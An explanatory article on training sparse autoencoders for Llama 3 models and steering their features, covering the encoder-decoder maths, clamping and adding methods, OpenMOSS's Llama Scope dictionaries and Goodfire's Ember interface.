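# Open sparse autoencoders for Llama 3 models and what steering their features has shown

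## What is a sparse autoencoder, and how does it steer a model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few parts, chosen from a list of thousands or millions. Researchers train SAEs on language models because these parts, called features, often match something a person can name, such as a landmark or a bug in a program. In feature steering, someone raises or lowers a feature's value while the model is generating text, which can change what the model writes. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

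Feature steering reached a wide audience in May 2024, when Anthropic put a version of its Claude 3 Sonnet model online for 24 hours with one feature turned far up. The feature was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), when asked how to spend ten dollars, the steered model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote one about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic had not added an instruction to the prompt or retrained the model.

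Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had described the method earlier the same week in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Anthropic has not released the model's weights or disclosed its size, so nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment on it. Others who wanted to try the method needed a model with downloadable weights, and many chose one from Meta's Llama 3 family.

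Five Llama 3 models matter here, all from 2024. The number before the "B" gives the size in billions of parameters.

- Llama 3 8B, on which the interpretability company Goodfire built its first public steering demo.
- Llama 3.1 8B, the subject of Llama Scope, a large set of SAEs from Fudan University.
- Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, small enough for hobbyists and students to work with.
- Llama 3.3 70B, by far the largest of the five.

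A base model has only gone through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. An instruct model is the same network after further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) uses the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, while Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes an SAE for the instruct version of Llama 3 8B. The two versions of a model have the same shape, so an SAE made for one will run on the other, though it may not work as well. Goodfire found that features from training on a non-chat model or on web text were interesting but transferred less well to chat. Its researchers conjecture that many features that govern the style of a reply are active on the special tokens of the chat format, which ordinary web text lacks.

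### The residual stream, and why single neurons mislead

Llama models are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which has 4,096 numbers in this model. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from this vector through a linear map and adds its output back to the vector. Anything added stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so a vector added halfway through the stack can affect everything computed afterward.

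The individual coordinates of the residual stream mean little, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices that connect to it can leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Neurons, the units inside a layer that each pass through their own nonlinear function, seem more likely to have individual meanings. Some do respond to one recognisable thing, but many don't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

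The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reproduced this effect by training tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each was usually absent, it represented more than two despite some interference between them, since rare features seldom occur together.

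Superposition can't fully explain why neurons mix concepts. Bricken and colleagues also tried to prevent superposition by training models with very few neurons active at once, and the neurons still mixed concepts. They explain why with a simple example of one neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. The model's average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature, but about 0.7 if it fires for two. Because training lowers the loss, it favours the neuron that fires for two.

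In either case, a concept is more likely to correspond to a direction (a particular mixture of coordinates) than to a single unit. Templeton and colleagues checked whether the feature directions in their smallest SAE simply matched individual neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

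An SAE has to find those directions without anyone telling it what to look for. It has two layers. The encoder takes the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a value for each of $F$ features, where $F$ is much larger than the length of $\mathbf{x}$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, $f_i$, is the feature's activation. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

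$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the direction the feature adds to the residual stream when active, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. The full set of features learned at one place in a model is called a dictionary.

Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small, on average over a great many tokens:

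$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, increases with each feature's activation and so pushes most features to zero on any given token. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without this penalty, the network could reproduce its input without separating anything. The factor $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match, which would leave the output unchanged.

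This loss doesn't measure what a feature means or how the larger model uses it. Features are labeled after training, usually by a language model that reads texts on which a feature is active and describes what they have in common. A feature could in principle track a concept perfectly and have no effect on the output. Bricken and colleagues see an advantage in leaving downstream effects out of training, because those effects can then serve as an independent check on a feature's interpretation, for example through steering.

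The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features with a nonzero value on a token. Over $N$ tokens it is

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \#\{i : f_i(\mathbf{x}_n) \neq 0\}$$

A low L0 makes descriptions shorter but less accurate. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives figures for dictionaries of 131,072 features trained on the residual stream of a small four-layer transformer, at three settings of the penalty $\lambda$. The last column measures how much of the transformer's ability to predict text remains when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

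| Penalty $\lambda$ | L0 | Normalised squared error | Prediction loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

No L0 setting is inherently correct. Researchers commonly believe that a lower L0 makes features easier to interpret, but Goodfire notes that L0 doesn't measure interpretability directly.

### Three activation functions

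SAEs differ mainly in how they decide which features count as active, and three methods recur in the work on Llama.

The original recipe, described above, uses ReLU with an L1 penalty. Its known defect is shrinkage. Because the penalty grows with the activation, training sets every active feature lower than accurate reconstruction would require. Goodfire still used this recipe for Llama 3 8B because its researchers worried that newer kinds of SAE contain some features that are active on a very large share of tokens, and they preferred the simple option to a long investigation.

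TopK drops the penalty. It keeps the $K$ largest activations on each token and sets all the others to zero, so that the loss is the reconstruction error alone and the researcher chooses L0 in advance. JumpReLU compares each feature with a threshold $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose five features have values of 3.0, 2.8, 2.6, 0.4 and −0.5 before this step. ReLU keeps the four positive ones. TopK with $K=2$ keeps 3.0 and 2.8 and discards 2.6, although it is nearly as strong. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 keeps the first three. On a token where only one value exceeds 1, JumpReLU would keep just that one, while TopK would also keep the next-highest value if it were positive. He and colleagues trained the Llama Scope SAEs with TopK and then converted them to JumpReLU, choosing the threshold so that $K$ features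 are active on average. After the conversion, whether a feature is active depends only on whether its own value exceeds the threshold. Gemma Scope, the corresponding set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, also uses JumpReLU.

### Changing one feature

Steering inserts the SAE into the running model. Templeton and colleagues on Claude and Goodfire on Llama 3 8B describe the same procedure:

1. Run the model up to the layer on which the SAE was trained, and take the residual stream $\mathbf{x}$.
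2. Encode $\mathbf{x}$ into feature activations, decode them into $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and record the reconstruction error $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$.
3. Replace the activation $f_i$ of the chosen feature with a new value $\tilde{f}_i$, and leave every other feature alone.
4. Decode the altered set of activations and add $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ back.
5. Put the resulting vector $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ in the place of $\mathbf{x}$ and run the remaining layers as usual.

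Templeton and colleagues did this at every token position, in the prompt as well as in the reply. Goodfire's SAE sits at layer 19.

Step 4 matters because reconstruction is never perfect. The Claude dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error term. A model that received only the reconstruction would lose that variance, and any change in its output might come from the loss rather than the feature. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but according to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, the best fit to the error as dictionaries grow is a power law plus a constant, so some error would remain at any size.

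With the error added back, the procedure simplifies a good deal. The decoder is a plain weighted sum, so all the terms that nobody touched cancel out, and what remains is

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} + (\tilde{f}_i - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Every intervention on a single feature therefore adds a multiple of its decoder direction to the residual stream. The three usual methods differ only in how they set that multiple.

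**Adding** puts in a fixed amount $\alpha$, whatever the feature was doing before:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Steering this way needs no encoder, or even an SAE, since any vector can take the place of $\mathbf{d}_i$. A common alternative is to average the model's activations over texts that contain a concept, subtract the average over texts that lack it, and add the resulting vector. Templeton and colleagues compared the two methods on seven concepts, using only a handful of example texts to build each alternative vector. The alternative worked about as well as the SAE feature on two concepts and gave no useful steering on the other five. This is weaker support for SAEs than it seems, because feature steering had already succeeded on all seven concepts. The researchers think the alternative might do as well or better with more examples, and they see the main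 value of a dictionary as providing directions nobody had thought to look for.

**Clamping** holds the feature at a fixed value $c$, so the size of the change depends on where the feature started:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Clamping a feature at zero removes it, which researchers call ablation. The value $c$ can also be negative. The encoder never produces a negative activation, but the decoder can take one and add the feature's direction with its sign reversed. Anthropic made Golden Gate Claude by clamping.

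**Multiplying** scales the existing activation by a factor $m$:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} + (m - 1)\,f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

If the feature is inactive, then $f_i(\mathbf{x}) = 0$, so the second term is zero and $\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x}$ for every $m$. Multiplying can strengthen or weaken a concept that is already present, but it can't introduce one. For example, if the Golden Gate Bridge feature stays at zero throughout a question about how to spend ten dollars and the model's answer, no multiplier would bring the bridge into that answer.

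The method suits a different purpose, testing whether a model uses a feature where it naturally occurs. Anthropic did this on the four-layer transformer by setting active features to zero or doubling them, then measuring how much worse the model predicted text. Changing the features had more effect than expected by chance, compared with other disturbances of similar size. Anthropic presented the result as preliminary.

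### A worked example

Suppose an invented residual stream has four dimensions, with $\mathbf{x} = (1, 5, 5, 7)$. Its length is $\sqrt{1 + 25 + 25 + 49} = 10$. The feature has the decoder direction $\mathbf{d} = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, -0.5)$, which has length 1, and the encoder uses the same weights with no offset. The feature's activation is then $0.5 + 2.5 + 2.5 - 3.5 = 2$.

At a second token the residual stream is $\mathbf{y} = (1, -5, 5, 7)$, also of length 10. The encoder's sum is $-3$, which ReLU turns into 0, so the feature is inactive. The table shows the effect of applying the number 6 in each of the three ways. Because $\mathbf{d}$ has length 1, the length of the change equals the number of units added along $\mathbf{d}$.

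| Intervention | Result for $\mathbf{x}$ (active, at 2) | Change, as share of length | Result for $\mathbf{y}$ (inactive) | Change, as share of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 6 | (4, 8, 8, 4) | 60% | (4, −2, 8, 4) | 60% |
| Clamp at 6 | (3, 7, 7, 5) | 40% | (4, −2, 8, 4) | 60% |
| Multiply by 6 | (6, 10, 10, 2) | 100% | (1, −5, 5, 7) | 0% |

Adding raises the feature equally on both tokens, to 8 on the first and 6 on the second. Clamping sets it to 6 on both, which is a larger change for the second token, where the feature was inactive. Multiplying changes the first token the most and has no effect on the second.

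The example also shows how the error term works. Suppose the SAE reconstructs $\mathbf{x}$ as $(1, 4, 5, 6)$, so the error is $(0, 1, 0, 1)$. Clamping the feature at 6 raises it by 4 and changes the reconstruction to $(3, 6, 7, 4)$. Adding the error back gives $(3, 7, 7, 5)$, the same vector as in the table.

### How strong is strong?

Templeton and colleagues express each clamp as a multiple of the feature's highest recorded activation. Clamping the bridge feature at 10 times its maximum led the model to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Clamping a feature for errors in code at 3 times its maximum made the model invent an error message for a program that had no error. When they clamped the same feature at −5 times its maximum and gave the model a program with a misspelled variable, it printed the result that the correct program would have given. Clamping a feature for addition at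 5 times its maximum led the model to report 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

All of these values are far outside the range the features reach on ordinary text, but Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to go that far to get interesting results. They suspect this is because steering changes a single feature, while in natural text several related features tend to be active together. At around 100 times the maximum, in either direction, the output typically broke down, for instance into one token repeated endlessly. Most of their experiments stayed between −10 and 10 times the maximum. Goodfire kept its demo for Llama 3 8B within a much narrower range, from −1 to 1 times the maximum it had recorded.

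Clamping two features at the same multiple of their recorded maximums can change the model's activations by very different amounts. In the worked example, suppose the feature's maximum is 0.5. Clamping it at 10 times that value on the inactive token adds a vector of length 5, half the length of the activation. If the maximum is 3, clamping it at 10 times the maximum adds a vector of length 30, and the steered activation consists almost entirely of one direction. The effect of clamping a feature at an absolute value also varies, because it depends on the length of the feature's decoder direction. Llama Scope rescales its decoder directions to length 1 after training and adjusts the encoder to match, so changing a feature by 6 moves the residual stream by exactly 6 units. In a dictionary without that rescaling, the same change could move the residual stream a lot for one feature and only slightly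 for another.

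## How was Llama Scope built, and how good are its dictionaries?

Llama Scope is a set of 256 dictionaries for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University released it in October 2024, partly to spare other researchers from training the same SAEs again. The team trained a narrow and a wide dictionary at each of four sites in each of the model's 32 layers. The narrow dictionaries have 32,768 features, eight times the number of dimensions in the residual stream, and the wide ones have 131,072, or 32 times that number. Together, the dictionaries have about 21 million features, and their encoders and decoders contain roughly 170 billion weights, more than 20 times as many as the model itself.

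### Four sites in each layer

Each layer of Llama writes to the residual stream twice. An attention block, which carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, adds a vector $\mathbf{a}$. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network that processes each token separately, then adds a vector $\mathbf{m}$:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{mid}} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{in}} + \mathbf{a}, \qquad \mathbf{x}_{\text{out}} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{mid}} + \mathbf{m}$$

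Llama Scope has ordinary SAEs for $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{m}$ and $\mathbf{x}_{\text{out}}$. It also has transcoders, which predict the MLP's output from its input, so their features approximate the MLP's computation.

| Site | Letter in the file name | Input | What the dictionary predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the layer | R | $\mathbf{x}_{\text{out}}$ | $\mathbf{x}_{\text{out}}$ |
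| Attention output | A | $\mathbf{a}$ | $\mathbf{a}$ |
| MLP output | M | $\mathbf{m}$ | $\mathbf{m}$ |
| Transcoder | TC | The MLP's input | $\mathbf{m}$ |

The name L15R-8x, for example, refers to the narrow dictionary for the residual stream after layer 15, with layers numbered from 0 to 31.

When steering, adding $\alpha\mathbf{d}$ to the MLP output changes $\mathbf{x}_{\text{out}}$ by exactly $\alpha\mathbf{d}$, so a direction from an R, M or TC dictionary can be added at the same point. A direction added to the attention output also passes through that layer's MLP, and may change the MLP's output. The sites differ more in which directions training is likely to find. An R dictionary has to account for everything the layers so far have written, whereas an M dictionary covers the contribution of a single MLP.

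### Changes to TopK training

Llama Scope trained its sparse autoencoders on 1,024-token documents from SlimPajama, an open collection of web pages, books, code and other writing. It modified TopK in three ways.

Llama Scope's training ranks features by the product of their activation $f_i$ and the length of their decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, while ordinary TopK ranks them by activation alone. Feature $i$ contributes the vector $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$, of length $f_i\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$, to the reconstruction, so ranking by $f_i$ alone matches the sizes of the contributions only when all decoder directions have the same length. Suppose one feature has an activation of 3 and a direction of length 0.5, while another has an activation of 2 and a direction of length 1. Ordinary TopK would rank the first higher, although it contributes only 1.5 units against 2. When the team later rescaled every direction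 to length 1, the product became the feature's activation.

They also began with a larger $K$ and lowered it gradually over the first tenth of training. In TopK, a feature outside the top $K$ for a token has no effect on that token's reconstruction, so training on that token can't improve the feature. If $K$ were small from the start, many randomly initialized features might never enter the top $K$. Starting with a larger $K$ gives more of them a chance to become useful before $K$ is lowered.

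The third change, converting to a JumpReLU threshold after training, makes it easier to clamp a single feature, which requires knowing its current activation. With a threshold, computing that activation takes only the feature's own encoder weights, whereas TopK requires computing all 32,768 or 131,072 features to see which are largest.

### Reconstruction and interpretability

Llama Scope compares its new recipe with the older one, which uses ReLU and an L1 penalty. With the new recipe, the average number of features active per token (L0) fell from about 150 to 50, and reconstruction was as good or better. Fifty features are about 0.15% of a narrow dictionary.

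They measured reconstruction in two ways. Explained variance compares the squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than the average activation scores 0. The other measure, added language-model loss, is how much worse the model predicts the next token when $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ replaces the real activation. The two measures can disagree because explained variance counts an error of a given size equally in every direction, while the model may depend heavily on some directions and barely use others.

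The team also examined a sample of features and could not interpret roughly 10% of them. To study feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, they compared the decoder directions in narrow and wide dictionaries. They concluded that splitting also brings out new features. A wide dictionary may therefore offer a more specific feature to steer with, but it has four times as many features to search as the narrow one.

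### Dead features in the attention dictionaries

He et al. advise against using Llama Scope's wide attention-output dictionaries because many of their features are inactive. The researchers had seen the same problem in GPT-2 Small and did not know the cause.

Members of the same team later proposed an explanation. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, re-evaluated the Llama Scope dictionaries and counted dead features, defined as those that never activate over 10 million tokens. They then compared the counts with the effective rank of the activations, a measure of how many dimensions the activations really use. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ are the singular values of the activation data (the amount of spread along each of its principal directions), then

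$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

Effective rank measures how evenly activations spread across directions, from 1 if they vary along a single direction to 4,096 if they vary equally along all 4,096. Attention outputs reached about 60% of the maximum, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, recovering over 99% of the downstream loss took 39.1% of the dimensions of the attention output and 96.9% of those of the residual stream.

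Dead features were more common at sites with a lower effective rank, which were the attention outputs of every layer and the MLP outputs of the last two. A feature that starts in a random direction may point largely into dimensions where the data barely varies, and so seldom activate. Wang and colleagues tested starting all features inside the subspace where the data does vary. Combined with an optimizer suited to sparse activity, this cut dead features from 87% to below 1% in an attention-output SAE with about a million features. Without that optimizer, many features at that size were still dead, and the researchers regard the causal mechanism as unresolved. Most feature steering uses the residual stream, where this problem is much smaller.

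### From the base model to the instruct model

OpenMOSS trained Llama Scope on the base model, but people usually want to steer a model that can hold a conversation. OpenMOSS therefore also ran the dictionaries on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where they transferred well except at the last layer. At layer 15, for example, the added loss was 0.090 on the instruct model and 0.162 on the base model.

If these losses are in nats, the usual unit, an added loss of 0.162 means the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 15% on a geometric average, and an added loss of 0.090 means it falls by about 9%. It would be odd if the dictionaries really fit a model they weren't trained on better than the one they were, and He and colleagues advise caution in interpreting the comparison. A smaller added loss need not mean a better fit, because added loss also depends on the test text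 and on how well each model predicted it to begin with.

An average over all tokens can also hide large errors on the few tokens that matter most in chat. Suppose a conversation has 500 tokens, and five are special tokens that mark the turns. If replacing the activations raised the loss on each of those five by 2 nats, that would add only 0.02 to the average. If Goodfire's researchers are right that these tokens carry many of the features for style, a dictionary trained on SlimPajama would have had little chance to learn those features, and it could still do well on the transfer test. The test does suggest that most of what the base-model dictionaries capture still exists in the instruct model.

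Llama Scope also evaluates the SAEs on contexts longer than the 1,024 tokens used in training. Activations may change with length, since attention can draw on more earlier text. In a long steered conversation, each token written under steering also becomes part of the context for the next, and a reconstruction test on ordinary long documents doesn't measure how the effects of steering accumulate.

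### What good reconstruction implies for steering

The main text of the Llama Scope paper reports no steering experiments, though other groups have since run some. The original evaluation measures how well the dictionaries describe the model's activity, and a dictionary can do this well without its features being useful for steering.

When the reconstruction error is added back, steering a feature only adds a multiple of its decoder direction, however accurate the reconstruction is. A dictionary with poor overall reconstruction could therefore steer well if it contained the right direction, and a more accurate dictionary might lack that direction. Reconstruction quality matters more when the error is left out, because the layer 15 dictionary would then raise the base model's loss by 0.162 before any feature was changed.

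Experiments on other SAEs fit this reasoning. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compares 13 Gemma Scope SAEs at a single layer, using steering to make the model resist jailbreak prompts. Neither L0 nor reconstruction error consistently predicted which SAEs gave the best balance of safety and usefulness. All 13 were reasonably good, though, so a very poor reconstruction might still hurt. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, a design called Matryoshka was far better at separating concepts than its slightly worse reconstruction would suggest.

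Interpretability predicts steering performance somewhat better, but still weakly. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranks SAEs by how interpretable their features are and by how well they steer, and finds a Kendall correlation of about 0.30. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a randomly chosen pair also steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among SAEs with few active features, which is mildly encouraging for Llama Scope, whose L0 is about 50.

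A more basic worry is that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the features the model uses. Nobody knows Llama's true features, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built artificial data with known features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point a sum of about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of SAE on this data, each with the correct number of features and the correct L0.

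When all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. The researchers then made some features far rarer than others, as they expect in real models. The frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 data points to 1 in 300,000. All four kinds now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones.

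This supports the method behind Llama Scope, although Korznikov and colleagues didn't test the modified version and their artificial features occur independently of one another. It also suggests that a dictionary with high overall scores may still lack a good direction for a rare concept.

The same researchers tested whether the usual metrics could distinguish a fully trained dictionary from a partly random one. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B, though the team also trained SAEs on layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. The explained variance is for JumpReLU SAEs, and the editing score is for BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the strongest activations across a batch of tokens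 instead of on each token separately.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Random decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |

The editing test is the closest of these to steering. It copies feature values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The soft-frozen dictionary did as well as the trained one, but its directions were only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction unrelated to that starting point, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully random decoder did clearly worse, so learning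 the directions helps.

The test also trains a mask that selects which of the many features to copy, so success shows that some combination of features can make the edit. Someone who steers usually picks one feature by its label and hopes that it works alone, but labels offer little assurance that it will. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe features and then predict from the descriptions where they would be active. Its predictions were almost as accurate for the soft-frozen dictionary (88%) as for the trained one (90%). Llama Scope's low share of uninterpretable features is a reason to try steering with its features, but it doesn't show that they will have the effects their labels suggest.

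Some researchers now train features to do more than reconstruct a model's activations. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), for example, describes a method that also trains the features at one layer to predict those at the next.

### Later releases and where to find them

OpenMOSS has released two further sets for models in the Llama family. The first, Llama Scope R1, dates from February 2025, according to *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing and searching SAE features. It covers a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to reason at length before answering. OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill* contains three variants, one trained on SlimPajama, one on worked mathematics problems and one on equal amounts of both. Comparing them could show how much the training text determines which features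 an SAE finds.

In April 2025 the team turned to attention with a method called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the 32 attention heads in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B with about 32,000 simpler ones, of which 128 are active on a token. Each head writes in a single direction, much like an SAE feature, and also shows which earlier tokens its information came from. In the sum 36 + 62, three of these heads together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and another to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, and only 36 fits all three. The researchers used Lorsa to trace computations, not to steer the model.

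Despite its name, Llama Scope 2 is for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. It combines transcoders and Lorsa, and Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* dates it to April 2026. The team's software for training and viewing dictionaries, OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, also has Llama in its name but works with other models.

The original Llama Scope is still available from the OpenMOSS-Team account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. SAELens, a widely used open-source library, can load the files. Neuronpedia has pages for both widths, such as *4-LLAMASCOPE-RES-32K* and *1-LLAMASCOPE-RES-131K*.

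## What did Goodfire release, and how did its Ember interface steer Llama?

OpenMOSS built Llama Scope to describe activity throughout one model. Goodfire wanted to let people change how a model behaves in conversation, so it trained one sparse autoencoder for each Llama model it worked on and built an interface for using it.

### From the research preview to open weights

Goodfire opened the first version, a research preview, on September 25, 2024. It was a chat window for Llama 3 8B Instruct that suggested features relevant to the model's reply and let the user turn them up or down. In November Goodfire released a software development kit (SDK), a Python library that gave programmers the same control. Goodfire's *Feature steering for reliable and expressive AI engineering* describes the SDK as a more direct form of prompting, because a prompt is an attempt to activate certain features and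 the SDK lets a developer change those features directly.

On December 23, 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, which ran Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on the company's servers. A user's program sent Ember a prompt and a list of feature changes, and Ember returned the steered text. Hosting was most useful for the larger model, whose weights take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision. Early users included the Japanese e-commerce company Rakuten and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and some partners used feature steering for red-teaming, the search for ways to make a model misbehave. That month, Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* presented an interactive map of the larger model's features.

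The weights of Ember's two dictionaries followed on January 10, 2025, with Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

| | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 19 (of 32) | 50 (of 80) |
| L0 | 91 | 121 |
| Training text | LMSYS-Chat-1M | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
| Features removed before release, including dead ones | about 30% | about 3.5% |
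| Licence | Llama 3.1 Community License | Llama 3.3 Community License |

Both dictionaries cover a layer about three-fifths of the way through their model. Neuronpedia numbers the 70B dictionary's features past 65,000, which suggests that it has 65,536 features, eight times the 8,192 dimensions of that model's residual stream. Goodfire's examples for the older Llama 3 8B use feature numbers in the same range.

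Goodfire's L0 of 91 isn't directly comparable with Llama Scope's, which is roughly 50. Goodfire started from the same ReLU recipe it had used for the preview, and with ReLU every positive activation counts toward L0, however tiny. Llama Scope's thresholds set weak activations to zero. In *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, an earlier version of the post about the preview, McGrath (2024) criticises L0 as too sensitive to this kind of noise. He adds that the common belief that a lower L0 indicates greater interpretability hadn't proved very accurate, at least below 100.

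Goodfire evaluated the open dictionaries partly by steering the models toward behaviours such as melancholy or anxiety while they wrote greetings, stories and answers to factual questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each reply from 0 to 10 for how coherently it showed the behaviour and how well it fitted the task. The announcement includes no results from this test and no reconstruction figures, so researchers have little basis for choosing between these dictionaries and Llama Scope.

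### Why Goodfire trained on chat logs

LMSYS-Chat-1M is a collection of one million real conversations between people and chatbots. For the preview, Goodfire ran the conversations through Llama 3 8B Instruct and saved the residual stream at layer 19 for every token. It shuffled the saved vectors before training the SAE on them, because tokens from the same conversation resemble one another and a batch full of them would be a lopsided sample.

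Goodfire had found web text from FineWeb, a large set of filtered web pages, less useful for chat. Since suitable chat data is scarce, the researchers also tried mixing conversations and instruction data with web text. The mixture produced a wider variety of features, but also far more dead and very rare ones. Many of the new features were easy to interpret, but they seemed to the researchers much worse for steering than the features from chat logs alone.

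They conjecture that a feature becomes interpretable before it becomes suitable for steering. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and therefore what label it gets, while steering uses the decoder direction. If the encoder learns faster, a feature can have an accurate label but a decoder direction that steers poorly. More varied training text makes this worse if the total amount stays the same. For example, replacing half of the conversations with web text halves the number of examples of a feature that occurs only in conversations.

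McGrath also reports that dictionaries trained on mixtures had several peaks in the histogram of how often their features were active, for reasons the researchers didn't fully understand. A good dictionary has a single peak, at around one token in a thousand. Very rare features were often dead or performed badly in steering. The 70B dictionary is in the region of a good one, since 121 of its 65,536 features are active per token, so the average feature is active on about one token in 540.

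All this rests on the researchers' experience, without published measurements. Experiments on artificial data by Korznikov and colleagues support one part of the explanation, since most of the SAEs in them missed the rare features. They don't show that chat logs are better than a mixture once there is enough training data, and Goodfire expected mixtures to do better at a larger scale.

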